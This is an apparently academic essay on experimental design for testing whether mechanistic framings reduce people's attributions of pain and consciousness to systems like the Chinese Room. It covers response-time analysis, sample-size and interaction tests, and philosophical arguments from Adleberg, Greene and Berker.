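The comparison in the 2011 experiment has another problem, which would remain even if close decisions took no longer than others. People who deny that insects have feelings may differ from those who deny that vehicles do. Suppose that half of the participants always answer in 0.8 seconds and the other half always take 1.2. The faster half rejects 10% of the insect pairs and the slower half rejects 50%, which gives the observed average of 30%. Both halves reject the vehicle pairs equally often.

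The average time for rejecting vehicles is then 1.0 seconds. But five in six insect rejections come from slow people, so their average is 1.13 seconds. Insects therefore seem to take longer to reject, although no individual spent more time on them. Comparing each person's times with that same person's usual speed avoids this mistake.

The problem is worse in framing experiments, because each person reads only one description and the description affects who says no. In the next example, 60 people in each group are sure that the system feels no pain and say so in 1.0 seconds. Another 40 are unsure and take 1.5 seconds, whatever they answer and whichever description they read.

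| Group | Sure people who say no | Unsure people who say no | Average time to say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-mechanistic | 60 | 20 | 1.13 s |
| Mechanistic | 60 | 36 | 1.19 s |

The mechanistic description persuades 16 unsure people to say no, and their slow answers raise the average time for "no" answers. This is the opposite of what Adleberg predicts, even though the description lowers attributions of consciousness as the hypothesis predicts. Selecting people by their answer is the same mistake as excluding those who fail a comprehension question after reading. The main comparison should therefore use the times of all answers. A researcher can also fit a drift-diffusion model to the answers and times, which separately estimates how strong the evidence was, how cautious people were and which answer they leaned toward at the start.

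### Answers that miss the deadline

A two-second limit removes the slowest answers, which are more common for the hardest pairs. Suppose reading and pressing a key take half a second, which leaves 1.5 seconds for the decision. In the drift-diffusion example, people would miss the deadline on about 17% of the close pairs but only 5% of the clear ones. Among answers given in time, the average decision time would be 0.66 seconds for the close pairs and 0.54 seconds for the clear ones. The deadline would cut the difference from 0.32 to 0.12 seconds.

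A longer limit reduces this loss. In another experiment that Krajbich and colleagues analysed, people had three seconds to choose between $25 immediately and a larger amount later, and they failed to answer on 2.6% of trials. Researchers should report the percentage of missed trials for every group and every type of pair. If people miss the deadline more often for insects than for vehicles, the average of the remaining times will make insects look easier to judge than they were.

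### Reading time and browser delays

The time on the clock also includes steps that have nothing to do with deciding. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* divides it into three parts:

**Response time** = time to take in the question + time to decide + time to press the key.

"Homunculi-headed robot" takes longer to read than "truck", so comparing response times for the two would mix reading time with decision time. One solution is to show the system first, wait until the participant has read it, and start timing when the property appears. A property such as "feels pain" is the same length for every system. Comparing response times between framings is easier than comparing them between systems, because every group judges the same system-property pairs.

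Another solution is to lock the keys while people read, but this discards information. If the keys unlock after three seconds, someone who decided after one second and someone who decided after two and a half may both press at the same moment. The recorded time then measures only how much longer than three seconds people needed.

Many researchers now collect response times over the internet, where each participant's browser, screen and keyboard add a delay. A small delay usually has little effect on comparisons of averages over many answers. Suppose the delay averages 60 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 20, while a person's own times have a standard deviation of 400. The average delay is the same for every pair that this person judges, so it drops out of the comparison. The variation in the delay increases the overall standard deviation only from 400 to about 400.5 milliseconds,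 because independent sources of variation add as squares.

Delays that differ between conditions are much more harmful. If the inside picture of the Chinese Room is a larger file and appears 100 milliseconds late, everyone in that group will seem to hesitate. The survey should load all pictures before the first question and start timing when the picture is visible. People on phones should not take part, because tapping a screen differs from pressing a key. Random assignment will only approximately balance the remaining differences in equipment. An interruption can add a minute to one response, so researchers should decide how to treat extreme times before collecting data.

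### Hurrying people, or making them reflect

Researchers can learn more by varying how long people have to think than by measuring how long they take. If people start out inclined to say yes and need time to override that inclination, those who have to answer quickly should say yes more often than those given longer. Krajbich and colleagues state that their criticism doesn't directly apply to experiments that vary the time limit. The 2011 experiment gave everyone the same two-second limit, so it was not one of these.

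However, a rise in "yes" answers is not enough, because hurried people also make more mistakes. The drift-diffusion model represents hurry by moving the boundaries closer together, so people answer on less evidence. The table shows what happens when the distance between the boundaries falls from 2 to 1. In the last row, the total again starts 0.4 units above the midpoint.

| Case | "Yes" answers, unhurried | "Yes" answers, hurried |
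|---|---|---|
| Clear "no", no initial inclination | 5% | 18% |
| Close "no", no initial inclination | 27% | 38% |
| Close "no", initial inclination to say yes | 48% | 85% |

In the first two rows, hurry raises the share of "yes" answers only by making answers more random, so it can't raise the share above 50%. In the last row, most hurried people say yes and about half of the unhurried ones say no. That result would be strong evidence of an initial inclination to say yes, provided that hurry didn't produce a similar majority for control properties. If the inclination were weaker, the share of hurried people who say yes might stay below half, and only a comparison with the controls could reveal the inclination.

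The time limit also has to be short enough to prevent reflection. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* relays a warning that even the faster of two sets of answers may be slow enough for deliberate thought. Two seconds may be enough for someone to remember that robots are machines. Researchers can try several limits in a pilot, and in the main study they should count missed answers instead of dropping them without mention.

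The reverse approach is to encourage reflection and see whether people change their answers. Sytsma describes three such studies, which asked whether Jimmy, the simple robot, "saw blue". In the first, participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and their scores were unrelated to what they said about Jimmy. In the second, they took the test first, to put them in a reflective mood, and most of those who solved at least one puzzle still said that Jimmy saw blue. In the third, the researchers printed the story so badly that people had to read it slowly, and most again said that he did.

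If reflection led people to deny that robots have any mental states, these attempts to encourage it should have produced a majority for "no". They are weaker evidence about pain, because reflection gives no reason to deny that a robot's camera detected a colour. It is also uncertain how much extra reflection the methods caused. *Slower is not always better* (Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues, 2017) found only a weak correlation between response times and correct answers among 391 people, even on the Cognitive Reflection Test, where success is supposed to depend on overriding a tempting answer.

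### Cognitive load

A cognitive load is an extra task that occupies part of a person's attention, such as memorising a pattern. If overriding an inclination takes effort, people under load should override it less often. *Cognitive load affects early processes involved in mentalizing robot behaviour* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2022) reports four online experiments on a related question, using the photographs of the robot iCub from the InStance test.

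In the first experiment, which involved no load, 79 people saw a mechanistic or a mentalistic description of a scene, then saw the other kind and chose whether to switch to it. They switched from mechanistic to mentalistic about 0.37 seconds faster than in the opposite direction, but they were no more likely to switch in one direction than the other.

The other three experiments each had 72 participants, who memorised a simple or complex pattern of black and white squares and later judged whether a second pattern matched it. They also chose between two descriptions of a scene. The experiments differed in when participants had to keep the pattern in mind.

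| When people held the pattern in mind | How much faster they chose mentalistic descriptions: simple pattern | Complex pattern | Did load change what they chose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| While viewing the scene and choosing | 0.07 s (could be chance) | 0.21 s | No |
| Only while choosing | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | No |
| Only while viewing the scene | 0.04 s (could be chance) | 0.40 s | Slightly more mentalistic choices |

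Spatola and colleagues concluded that people interpret a robot's behaviour in terms of mental states by default, and that mechanistic interpretations take more effort while people are forming their first idea of the scene. This fits Adleberg's view that first impressions matter. The result is also better evidence than a simple difference in speed between two kinds of answer, because the researchers varied the cognitive load themselves.

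The iCub study still falls short of the evidence Adleberg needs. The load changed how quickly people chose a description but had little effect on which one they chose. In the last experiment, it increased mentalistic choices by about five percentage points, but this effect was barely statistically significant, and a second analysis combining speed and choice found no reliable effect of load. The keys were also locked for the first three seconds after the descriptions appeared, so the response times exclude much of the decision. And people can prefer the sentence "iCub understood that the girl wants the ball" without believing that iCub feels anything.

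The researchers matched their materials more carefully than many timing studies do. For the three load experiments, they dropped nine of the 34 scenarios because the two descriptions in each differed in length by more than 15 characters. The load was fairly mild, however. In a pretest, people recalled 81% of the simple patterns and 71% of the complex ones, so even the complex patterns may have left them plenty of attention to spare.

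A test of Adleberg's hypothesis would combine cognitive load with framing and ask about pain. People shown the Chinese Room from outside should be inclined to attribute pain to it and have to suppress that inclination, while those shown the inside should have little to suppress. Load should therefore raise "yes" answers mainly in the outside group. If it raised them from 20% to 32% in the outside group and from 10% to 12% in the inside group, the extra rise of 10 points would fit the hypothesis. Part of that difference could come from random answering, which affects close decisions differently from clear ones, so both groups should also answer control questions that have similar percentages of "yes" answers without load. The load should come while people look at the picture, since that is when Spatola and colleagues found an effect.

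### Changes of mind

The most direct way to detect a first inclination is to ask participants for an immediate answer, then let them take as long as they like to give a final one. If people override an inclination to attribute pain, many should change their answers from "yes" to "no".

Psychologists already use this procedure to study reasoning. *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* reports an experiment in which 40 people gave a first answer, rated how right it felt and then reconsidered it. When they changed their answer, the first one had felt less right (3.86 on average, compared with 5.35 when they kept it) and they spent longer reconsidering (about 20 seconds, compared with 11). A study of consciousness could collect the same ratings, because a confident "yes" that changes to "no" is better evidence of a genuine inclination to say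 "yes" than a guess that changes the same way.

Guessing can produce the expected pattern. Suppose that 90 of 100 people finally say no and 10 say yes, and that one in five in each group guessed the first time. Of the 18 guessers who finally say no, 9 will have started with "yes". Of the 2 who finally say yes, 1 will have started with "no". Nine people therefore change from "yes" to "no" and one changes the other way, even though nobody had an initial inclination to override. A control property that 90 people finally reject would show the same nine-to-one ratio, so changes of mind about pain are informative only if they are more one-sided than that.

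Because people may stick to their first answer, a random half of the participants should give only a final one. If their answers match the final answers of those who answered twice, asking for a first answer didn't affect the final one. The researcher can then compare first answers across framings. On Adleberg's account, a mechanistic description should reduce the number of people who first answer "yes", not only make them more likely to change that answer.

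## Assigning participants, sample size and analysis

Once the texts and questions are ready, researchers must decide who reads which text, how many people to recruit and how to analyse the answers. The effect they are looking for is probably small, so a poor choice in any of these could hide it. Recruiting more people solves some of these problems, but a study also needs to ask about enough systems.

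### One framing per person, or both?

If everyone reads both framings, a person's habit of giving low ratings doesn't affect the difference between their two ratings, so the estimate is more precise. According to simulations of economic experiments in *Statistical Power of Within and Between-Subjects Designs in Economic Experiments* (2014), a study that gives each person only one treatment needs four to eight times as many participants as one that gives each person both. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, recommended measuring people's answers more than once "whenever possible".

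Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested that advice by repeating six political science experiments with 13,163 American adults. For each person, they randomly chose which experiments measured opinion twice and which only once. Measuring twice typically halved the standard error, which is the usual size of the chance error in an estimate, but also shrank the effects by about 20%. Measuring twice is still worthwhile, because an effect 0.8 times as large with half the standard error is as easy to detect as the full effect measured once in about 2.5 times as many people.

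The bargain is worse for a mechanistic framing. In one of those experiments, people rated spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", and reading one phrase taught them nothing new about the other. But someone who has read about the man and his rulebook can't forget them when the next text describes the Chinese Room from outside. This lasting influence of the first text on the second rating is called carry-over. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show how it distorts an estimate that combines both rounds. In a framing study, their result becomes:

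**Combined estimate** = true effect + (carry-over from the non-mechanistic text − carry-over from the mechanistic text) ÷ 2

Suppose the mechanistic text lowers ratings by 0.4 points, and people who read it first also rate the system 0.3 points lower in the second round than they otherwise would. If the non-mechanistic text has no carry-over, the combined estimate is −0.4 + (0 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = −0.25, which understates the effect by more than a third. Carry-over doesn't bias the estimate if it is equal in both orders, but there is good reason to expect it to be unequal here.

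Researchers can't solve the problem by combining the rounds whenever a test finds no unequal carry-over, because the test can miss differences large enough to distort the results. In a welfare experiment that Liu and Zhang reanalysed, the first round alone had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 points on a three-point scale, but the carry-over test had the same chance only if carry-over differed by 0.34 points. If it differed by 0.19 points, researchers who followed this procedure would report 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect only 43% of the time.

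Reading both texts also makes the study's purpose obvious. de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* that good design is normally enough to deal with participants who try to confirm the hypothesis, and one easy design choice is to show each person only one framing. A compromise would be to give each person a mechanistic text about some systems and a non-mechanistic text about others. This hides the contrast better, but someone who has just worked out how the homunculi-headed robot operates may keep thinking about parts when they read about the Nation of China.

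The best main design therefore has three arms of equal size: mechanistic, non-mechanistic and neutral. Each person stays in one arm and reads about every system in that framing. Researchers need the neutral arm to tell whether one framing lowers attributions or the other raises them. After the main ratings, they can still show people the other text and ask again, because the first round is a valid experiment by itself.

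They can also recover some of the lost precision by asking everyone, before any framing, how likely it is that each of a few animals feels pain. If those ratings correlate at 0.5 with the later ratings of the systems, adjusting for them reduces the number of people needed by a quarter. This can't introduce the bias that Montgomery and colleagues described, which comes from adjusting for answers given after the framing, because the framing can't affect ratings people have already given.

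### How many people

A study's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant effect if an effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. To be significant at the 5% level, a difference between two groups has to be about 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of studies to pass that threshold, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of a standardised difference *d* is about √(2/*n*). Setting *d* equal to 2.8 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives a simple rule:

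**People per group** ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

| Standardised difference | People per group | Total for three arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 17 | 51 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 189 |
| 0.25 | 251 | 753 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 1,176 |

Halving the effect size quadruples the number of people needed. For 90% power, 21 replaces 15.7, so an effect of 0.5 needs 84 people per group. Chen and colleagues planned for at least 90, using the same effect size and power but a slightly different test.

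The first row comes from Björnsson and Shepherd's first humanoid experiment and is a poor basis for planning. That experiment changed a fact about the humanoid, and the gap shrank when they repeated the study with revised materials. Large early results are also generally suspect. Lakens notes in slides on choosing a sample size that nobody knows the true effect size in advance and that published estimates are biased. With 17 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.7 to be significant. If the true effect were 0.2, the study would have about a 9% chance of detecting it, and any significant result in the right direction would be at least 3.5 times the true effect.

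A better approach is to decide on the smallest effect that would matter and choose a sample size that can detect it. For a mechanistic framing, 0.2 is a reasonable choice, which takes 392 people per group. But 0.2 is at the upper end of the most likely range for this effect, so a study of that size could still miss a real effect of 0.1, which would take 1,570 people per group to detect.

### Why three systems are not enough

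Researchers who test the Chinese Room, the homunculi-headed robot and the Nation of China usually want to draw a conclusion about mechanistic descriptions in general. The three systems are then a sample, just as the participants are. A framing may have a large effect on judgments of one system and none on judgments of another, so three different systems might give a different average effect.

Herbert Clark raised this problem in 1973 for experiments on language, where researchers tested a few words and drew conclusions about all words. Judd, Westfall and Kenny complained in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) that analyses still seldom took it into account. Ignoring it leads researchers to find effects that aren't there. Suppose a framing has no effect on average but raises ratings of some systems and lowers ratings of others, so that its effect has a standard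 deviation of 0.2 points across systems. A study tests three systems, with enough people that the standard error from sampling people is only 0.065 points. An analysis that ignores the differences between systems will find a significant general effect about a third of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Adding more people makes this worse, because it shrinks the standard error without averaging out the differences between the three systems.

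If the analysis does account for variation between systems, it avoids the false positives but has low power. Suppose a study of three systems has so many participants that it measures the effect on each system perfectly, and the drops are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 points. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the standard error is 0.2 ÷ √3 = 0.115 and the average is 3.46 standard errors from zero. The threshold for significance is 4.30 standard errors, because three numbers give a poor estimate of how much systems vary. The result is therefore not significant, even though the framing lowered the ratings of every system and more participants would not make the three measurements any more precise.

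*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives the power formula for this design. The figures in the table are calculated from this formula for a study with unlimited participants, so they are the limits that power approaches as more people take part.

| Number of systems | Effects vary by half their average | Effects vary by as much as their average |
|---|---|---|
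| 3 | 47% | 18% |
| 5 | 91% | 40% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 80% |
| 20 | Over 99% | 99% |

Nobody knows how much the effect of a mechanistic framing varies from system to system. Five systems are enough if it varies by half its average, but a study needs at least ten if it varies by as much as its average. Machines like the Velm are easy to invent, so the main work is writing and pretesting the texts. Participants don't have to rate every system. Judd and colleagues suggest dividing a large set into groups, so 20 systems could be split into four groups of five, with each person rating one group. Because effects can vary between examples, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that anyone repeating a study use new examples, and often more of them.

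Alternatively, researchers can limit their conclusion to the systems they tested. A philosopher may only want to know whether framing affects what people say about Searle's room and Block's two systems. The study then needs only those three cases, because they aren't a sample from a larger set.

### Why the interaction is the test

A general reluctance to say yes could also lower attributions of pain, so the test of Adleberg's hypothesis is whether the mechanistic framing lowers pain attributions more than it lowers attributions of the control properties. Such a difference would be an interaction between framing and property type.

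Chen and colleagues found an interaction of this kind. People who watched the companion video rated language models higher than other participants did on emotional and cognitive capacities, but not on physiological ones (1.14 against 1.12 out of 7). The video therefore hadn't just made people give higher ratings on everything.

The study must test whether ratings fall more for pain than for the controls. A significant drop for pain and a nonsignificant drop for the controls are not enough. Suppose ratings fall by 0.25 points for pain and 0.15 for the controls, each with a standard error of 0.12. Only the drop for pain is significant, but the difference between the drops is 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.17 if the two estimates are independent, so the study gives no good reason to think that the framing affects pain in particular.

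For yes-or-no answers, a suitable model works with odds, which are the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of "no" answers. Let *F* be 1 for the mechanistic framing and 0 for the neutral text, and let *C* be 1 for a conscious state and 0 for a control property. Then:

**Log odds of "yes"** = *b*₀ + *b*₁*F* + *b*₂*C* + *b*₃*FC* + person effects + system effects

Here *b*₁ is the effect of the framing on control properties, *b*₂ is the difference between the two types of property under the neutral text, and *b*₃ is the interaction, which tests the hypothesis. The person effects allow some people to say yes more often than others, and to differ in how readily they attribute conscious states in particular. They can't include differences in how people respond to framing, because each person sees only one. The system effects allow every part of the model to vary between systems, including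 the interaction. In the lme4 package for the statistics program R, the formula is:

`yes ~ F * C + (C | person) + (F * C | system)`

With only a few systems, the software may fail to fit the full model. Judd and colleagues advise starting with every varying effect that the design can estimate and dropping the more complex ones only if necessary. Here that could mean dropping the correlations between system effects first but keeping the variation in the interaction, because omitting it would bring back the false positives. The same model works for 7-point ratings if the average rating replaces the log odds.

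The model treats pain and happiness as the only conscious states of interest. A claim about conscious states in general would require sampling more states and including varying effects for them in the model too.

### A worked example

In this invented example, 200 people read each text about one system and answer one question of each type.

| | Mechanistic | Neutral | Odds under mechanistic ÷ odds under neutral |
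|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to the conscious state | 10% (odds 0.111) | 25% (odds 0.333) | 0.33 |
| "Yes" to the control property | 60% (odds 1.50) | 62% (odds 1.63) | 0.92 |

The mechanistic framing cut the odds of a "yes" to a third for the conscious state (odds ratio 0.33) but hardly changed them for the control (0.92). Dividing the first ratio by the second gives an interaction odds ratio of 0.36. A ratio of 1 would mean that the framing affected both types of property equally. In the model, *b*₃ is the natural logarithm of this ratio, about −1.0.

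If we treat all the answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 0.72. Even the weakest effect in that range would support the hypothesis for this system. With several systems, the interval would also have to allow for differences between them. A model with person effects will usually give a ratio somewhat further from 1 than the one in the table, because it compares odds among people of the same kind rather than across whole groups.

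Whether there is an interaction can depend on whether researchers measure changes in percentage points or in odds. Suppose "yes" answers fell from 20% to 10% for pain and from 60% to 40% for the control. The control fell twice as much in percentage points, but the odds of a "yes" fell to 0.44 of their former value for both, so there is no interaction in odds. The two measures can't disagree in this way if pain and the controls start from the same percentage in the neutral arm, which is another reason to choose controls that people are about as unsure of as they are about pain.

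An interaction can also require more people than the rule above suggests. If each person rates pain and controls, the researcher can subtract one rating from the other and compare these differences between groups. The number needed then depends on the correlation *r* between the two ratings:

**People per group** ≈ (15.7 ÷ *d*²) × 2(1 − *r*)

Here *d* is the extra drop in pain ratings, in standard deviations of a single rating. If *r* is 0.5, the study still needs 392 people per group to detect an effect of 0.2. But ratings of pain and weight are probably only weakly correlated. If *r* is only 0.2, the study needs about 627 people per group, or 1,881 in all. At $15 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid, a 15-minute survey of 1,881 people would cost about $7,000 before the platform's fees.

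Asking one group of people about pain and another about controls would be far less efficient. Detecting the same interaction would then take four times as many people in total as a simple comparison of two framings. This is easy to miss because a popular power calculator can seem to give the same number for both, as *On Calculating Power for Interactions in 2 x 2 Factorial Designs* explains. In the study by Hou and colleagues, for example, the combined data provided fairly clear evidence about the effect of anthropomorphic wording. But different people read about language models and recommendation systems, and the evidence on whether the effect differed between the two was inconclusive for 9 of the 13 outcomes.

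### Supporting a claim of no effect

A result that isn't significant may only mean that the study was too small. To support a claim of no effect, researchers can use an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. They set limits in advance, such as a standardised difference of 0.2 in either direction. If the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within those limits, they can conclude that any effect is too small to matter. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

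With 392 people per group, the standard error is 0.071. The same study could then produce any of these results:

| Observed difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | −0.17 to 0.07 | Any effect is smaller than 0.2 |
| −0.12 | −0.24 to 0.00 | Inconclusive |
| −0.25 | −0.37 to −0.13 | The framing lowers ratings |

If the true effect is zero, an 80% chance of passing this test requires about 17.1 ÷ *d*² people per group, where *d* is the limit. For a limit of 0.2, that is 428 people per group.

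Another option is a Bayes factor, which Hou and colleagues used. Its value depends on how large an effect the researcher expects. Let *s* be the standard error, *z* the observed difference divided by *s*, and *t* the typical size of effect if there is one. If effects of either sign are equally likely and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *t*, then:

**Bayes factor for no effect** = √(1 + *t*²/*s*²) × e^(−*z*²*t*² ÷ (2(*t*² + *s*²)))

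For the observed difference of −0.05, an expected effect of about 0.2 gives a Bayes factor of 2.4, which is inconclusive by the standard that Hou and colleagues used. An expected effect of about 0.5 gives 5.6, which counts as evidence for no effect. The same data thus give stronger evidence for no effect when the researcher expects a larger one. A framing study should therefore use 0.2 as the expected size and also report the results for 0.1 and 0.4. It should present the equivalence test first because that test is easier to explain.

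Neither method can correct for a floor effect. Researchers should therefore conclude that the mechanistic text had no effect only if ratings had room to fall and the manipulation check showed that people who read that text thought more about the system's parts than other participants did.

### What to fix in a preregistration

A preregistration is a dated plan that researchers file before they collect data. It prevents them from trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked. For this study, it should fix:

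- **The main test:** the interaction between framing and property type, comparing the mechanistic arm with the neutral one. The non-mechanistic arm and the response times are secondary.
- **The materials:** the final texts, systems and properties, including which controls count in the main test.
- **The sample:** the number of people per arm, the panel, and a rule for stopping that doesn't depend on the results.
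- **Exclusions:** screening only before random assignment, with everyone assigned to an arm kept in the main analysis.
- **The model:** its formula, the scale for measuring the interaction, and what to drop if the software can't fit it.
- **The conclusions:** the smallest effect that matters, the expected size for the Bayes factor, and the result that would count against the hypothesis.

Before filing the plan, researchers should run the complete analysis on invented data, which usually reveals a decision they have forgotten to make.

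A preregistered rule can still be flawed. Chen and colleagues preregistered their exclusions, but these relied on behaviour after the videos, such as how long people spent on the ratings, so the videos could have affected who stayed in the sample. This probably did little harm, because they excluded only 19 of 489 people. Researchers can also depart from a plan if they say so. Jordan and colleagues had planned a flexible analysis of whether the distance between two questions mattered, but it showed no consistent pattern, so they reported a simpler analysis and explained the change.

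## What a result would show about consciousness

If a mechanistic framing lowers attributions of pain more than it lowers ratings of the control properties, as Adleberg expects, the study would show how framing affects readers' judgments. Adleberg wants to conclude further that the intuitions Block and Searle relied on are no guide to which systems are conscious. That conclusion needs an extra premise, which only some framing experiments can support.

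### The argument from irrelevant factors

Adleberg argues from two premises:

- **Influence premise:** Describing a system mechanistically affects our intuitions about whether it could be conscious.
- **Irrelevance premise:** Whether someone describes a system mechanistically has no bearing on whether it is conscious.
- **Conclusion:** When someone has described a system mechanistically, our intuitions don't reliably indicate whether it is conscious.

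The conclusion leaves open whether the Nation of China is conscious. It removes one objection to functionalism but doesn't give a reason to believe it.

Adleberg compares these intuitions to moral judgments that people make while disgusted. Schnall and colleagues reported in 2008 that people condemned characters in stories more severely in a foul-smelling room or after a disgusting film. The smell and the film had nothing to do with how badly the characters behaved, so we should trust those judgments less than usual.

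But a judgment can still be evidence even if a mechanistic description makes it less trustworthy. Suppose people who read non-mechanistic descriptions deny consciousness to 10% of conscious systems and 70% of non-conscious ones, and mechanistic descriptions raise these figures to 30% and 90%. A denial after a non-mechanistic description is then seven times as likely if the system isn't conscious as if it is. After a mechanistic description, it is three times as likely, so the denial is weaker evidence. It would be no evidence at all only if people denied consciousness equally often to both kinds of system.

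The size of the effect therefore matters. Suppose that after reading a neutral description, 80% of people deny that the Nation of China feels pain. If their underlying opinions follow a bell curve, a mechanistic description that reduced willingness to attribute pain by 0.2 standard deviations, the top of the most likely range, would raise that figure to about 85%. Most of the denials would then need another explanation. Adleberg could answer that even the neutral description makes people think about parts, but the experiment would not have shown this.

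### Greene's argument about morality

Adleberg notes that Joshua Greene had used the same kind of argument in ethics. Greene studied dilemmas in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, the driver can turn it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Many people who accept turning the trolley refuse to push the man. The refusal is typical of deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even if they lead to the best outcome. Consequentialism judges acts by their outcomes and favours saving the five.

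Greene's brain-imaging studies linked deontological answers to emotion, and he proposed that the emotion responds to how "up close and personal" the harm is. Harming someone with your hands is surely no worse than causing the same harm from a distance, so Greene concluded that we should distrust deontological intuitions but not consequentialist ones.

In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), Selim Berker doubted that Greene had identified what people were responding to. In a later study by Greene's group, many participants refused to assume that the five people would certainly survive, and these participants were more likely to reject sacrificing one person to save them. They were judging a riskier act than the one described. A framing study could have the same problem if readers of a non-mechanistic text imagine a brain inside the machine.

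Berker also argued that a factor can seem irrelevant only because its description is loose. "Up close and personal" sounds morally trivial, but Greene's more exact criteria, which concerned starting a new threat that seriously injures someone, sound much less so. Similarly, "the text mentioned parts" sounds irrelevant to consciousness, but "the text revealed that the system has no brain" may not.

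Berker's main objection is that the brain scans contribute nothing to Greene's argument. Greene has to decide by reflection alone that personal contact is morally irrelevant. Once he has, it makes no difference whether the intuition came from an emotional process or another kind. The imaging by Jack and colleagues plays a similarly limited role for Adleberg. It may help explain why mechanistic descriptions affect readers, but it can't show that the descriptions mislead them.

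A survey is more useful to Adleberg than the scans were to Greene, because without one we wouldn't know whether the influence premise is true. Adleberg's irrelevance premise is also easier to defend. Pushing a man and turning a trolley are different acts, so philosophers can reasonably disagree about whether the difference matters. But Adleberg points out that people don't lose consciousness when we think of them as machines. Likewise, two descriptions of the Chinese Room are of the same system, and changing the description doesn't change whether that system is conscious.

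### Descriptions that reveal relevant facts

The irrelevance premise is true if it concerns only the act of describing a system. But a mechanistic description also contains information, which can be relevant to whether the system is conscious. Searle's readers learn that the room works by a rulebook, which they could not have known from its answers. This should matter even to a functionalist, because systems that give the same answers can have internal states with different causal roles.

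Other theories make the mechanism even more important. In *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, Khadangi (2026) proposes that a candidate for consciousness must be a continuing physical process whose earlier choices affect its later ones. If someone destroys the process and rebuilds it elsewhere from a saved record, the replacement may behave identically, but it doesn't continue the original's causal history. Khadangi also conjectures that such a history is enough for minimal consciousness. The paper's experiments on language models don't test that conjecture, but if it were true, facts about copying and restarting a system would bear directly on whether it is conscious.

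In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) gives a reason why mechanism may matter more for some mental states than for others. Some people report having little or no mental imagery but can still work out how a rotated object would look. We say that they do this without imagery, rather than with an unusual kind of imagery, so our concept of imagery seems to require a particular way of doing the task. Shevlin calls such concepts "deep" and suggests that pain and emotion may be among them. Belief and desire are "shallow", because we apply them with little regard for internal mechanism.

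If Shevlin is right, a reader who learns that a machine has nothing like nerves has good reason to doubt that it feels pain. Questions about pain are then a poor test of the irrelevance premise when the two texts contain different facts, and questions about happiness are no better. Questions about beliefs would avoid this difficulty but would no longer test whether people attribute consciousness, so researchers have to solve the problem through the design of the experiment.

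| Comparison | What differs | Would lower attributions support the irrelevance premise? |
|---|---|---|
| Same text, followed by questions about the parts or about the behaviour | Attention | Yes, if the questions are equally hard and readers don't take them as hints |
| Same two passages in a different order | Which passage readers saw first | Yes, if they remember both |
| Same text with an inside or outside picture | Attention, and anything visible in only one picture | Only if the pictures reveal the same facts |
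| A text about the rulebook against one about the answers | What readers know about the mechanism | No |
| A deterministic humanoid against an indeterministic one | A fact about the humanoid | No |

The last two comparisons can still support the influence premise. They would also show which facts people treat as relevant to consciousness, though people could be wrong about that. The first two come closest to information equivalence, because everyone has the same facts when they answer. If the groups' average ratings still differ, at least one group has responded to something other than the evidence.

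### Hidden minds and imagined minds

The experiment wouldn't show which group was mistaken. Readers who concentrated on the parts might have missed signs of a mind, or the other readers might have imagined a mind that isn't there. Even if both groups had the same facts, a question about the rulebook could remind one group of something important that the other forgot.

Adleberg favours the first reading. In the comparison with the microphone and the infrared detector, the detector gives no signal when it is switched off, even if there is infrared light, so a missing signal doesn't show that the light is absent. Leibniz's mill illustrates this kind of error. If we pictured a person as a mill full of moving parts, we might wrongly doubt that the person feels anything.

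However, a detector can give false alarms. People who watch Heider and Simmel's triangles feel inclined to say that one is angry, though the triangles have no feelings. Adleberg argues against Barnett that a candlestick on a table seems mindless while the dancing one in *Beauty and the Beast* seems conscious, even though we think of each as a single thing. The example also shows that we can be inclined to see a mind where there is none. Much of the evidence that unexplained behaviour makes us see agents comes from things that have no minds.

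Jack and colleagues suggested two reasons why social and mechanical thinking might suppress each other, and neither settles which kind misleads us. The first is that each predicts different things well. We would predict badly if we treated a person like a billiard ball, or expected a billiard ball to change course because it wanted to reach the pocket. But a way of thinking can help us predict behaviour without helping us detect experiences. They preferred the second reason, which is that people need to separate those who deserve moral concern from objects they can freely manipulate. If so, mechanical thinking might make us overlook the feelings of something that has them, but it would do no harm when we are fixing a car.

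A neutral arm also doesn't show whether a framing makes people's judgments more accurate, because the average rating in that arm may itself be wrong. If the Velm feels nothing, a framing that lowers its average rating from 3.0 to 2.4 has made people more accurate.

To find out which framing misleads people, researchers could test both on systems whose status is hardly in doubt, without naming them. One text might describe a dog that jerks away from a hot stove, and another a robot vacuum cleaner that backs away from a heater. Each text would cover both the parts and the behaviour, and only the questions afterwards would direct attention to one or the other. Suppose people gave these ratings for feeling pain:

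| Attention directed to | Dog | Vacuum cleaner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Behaviour | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

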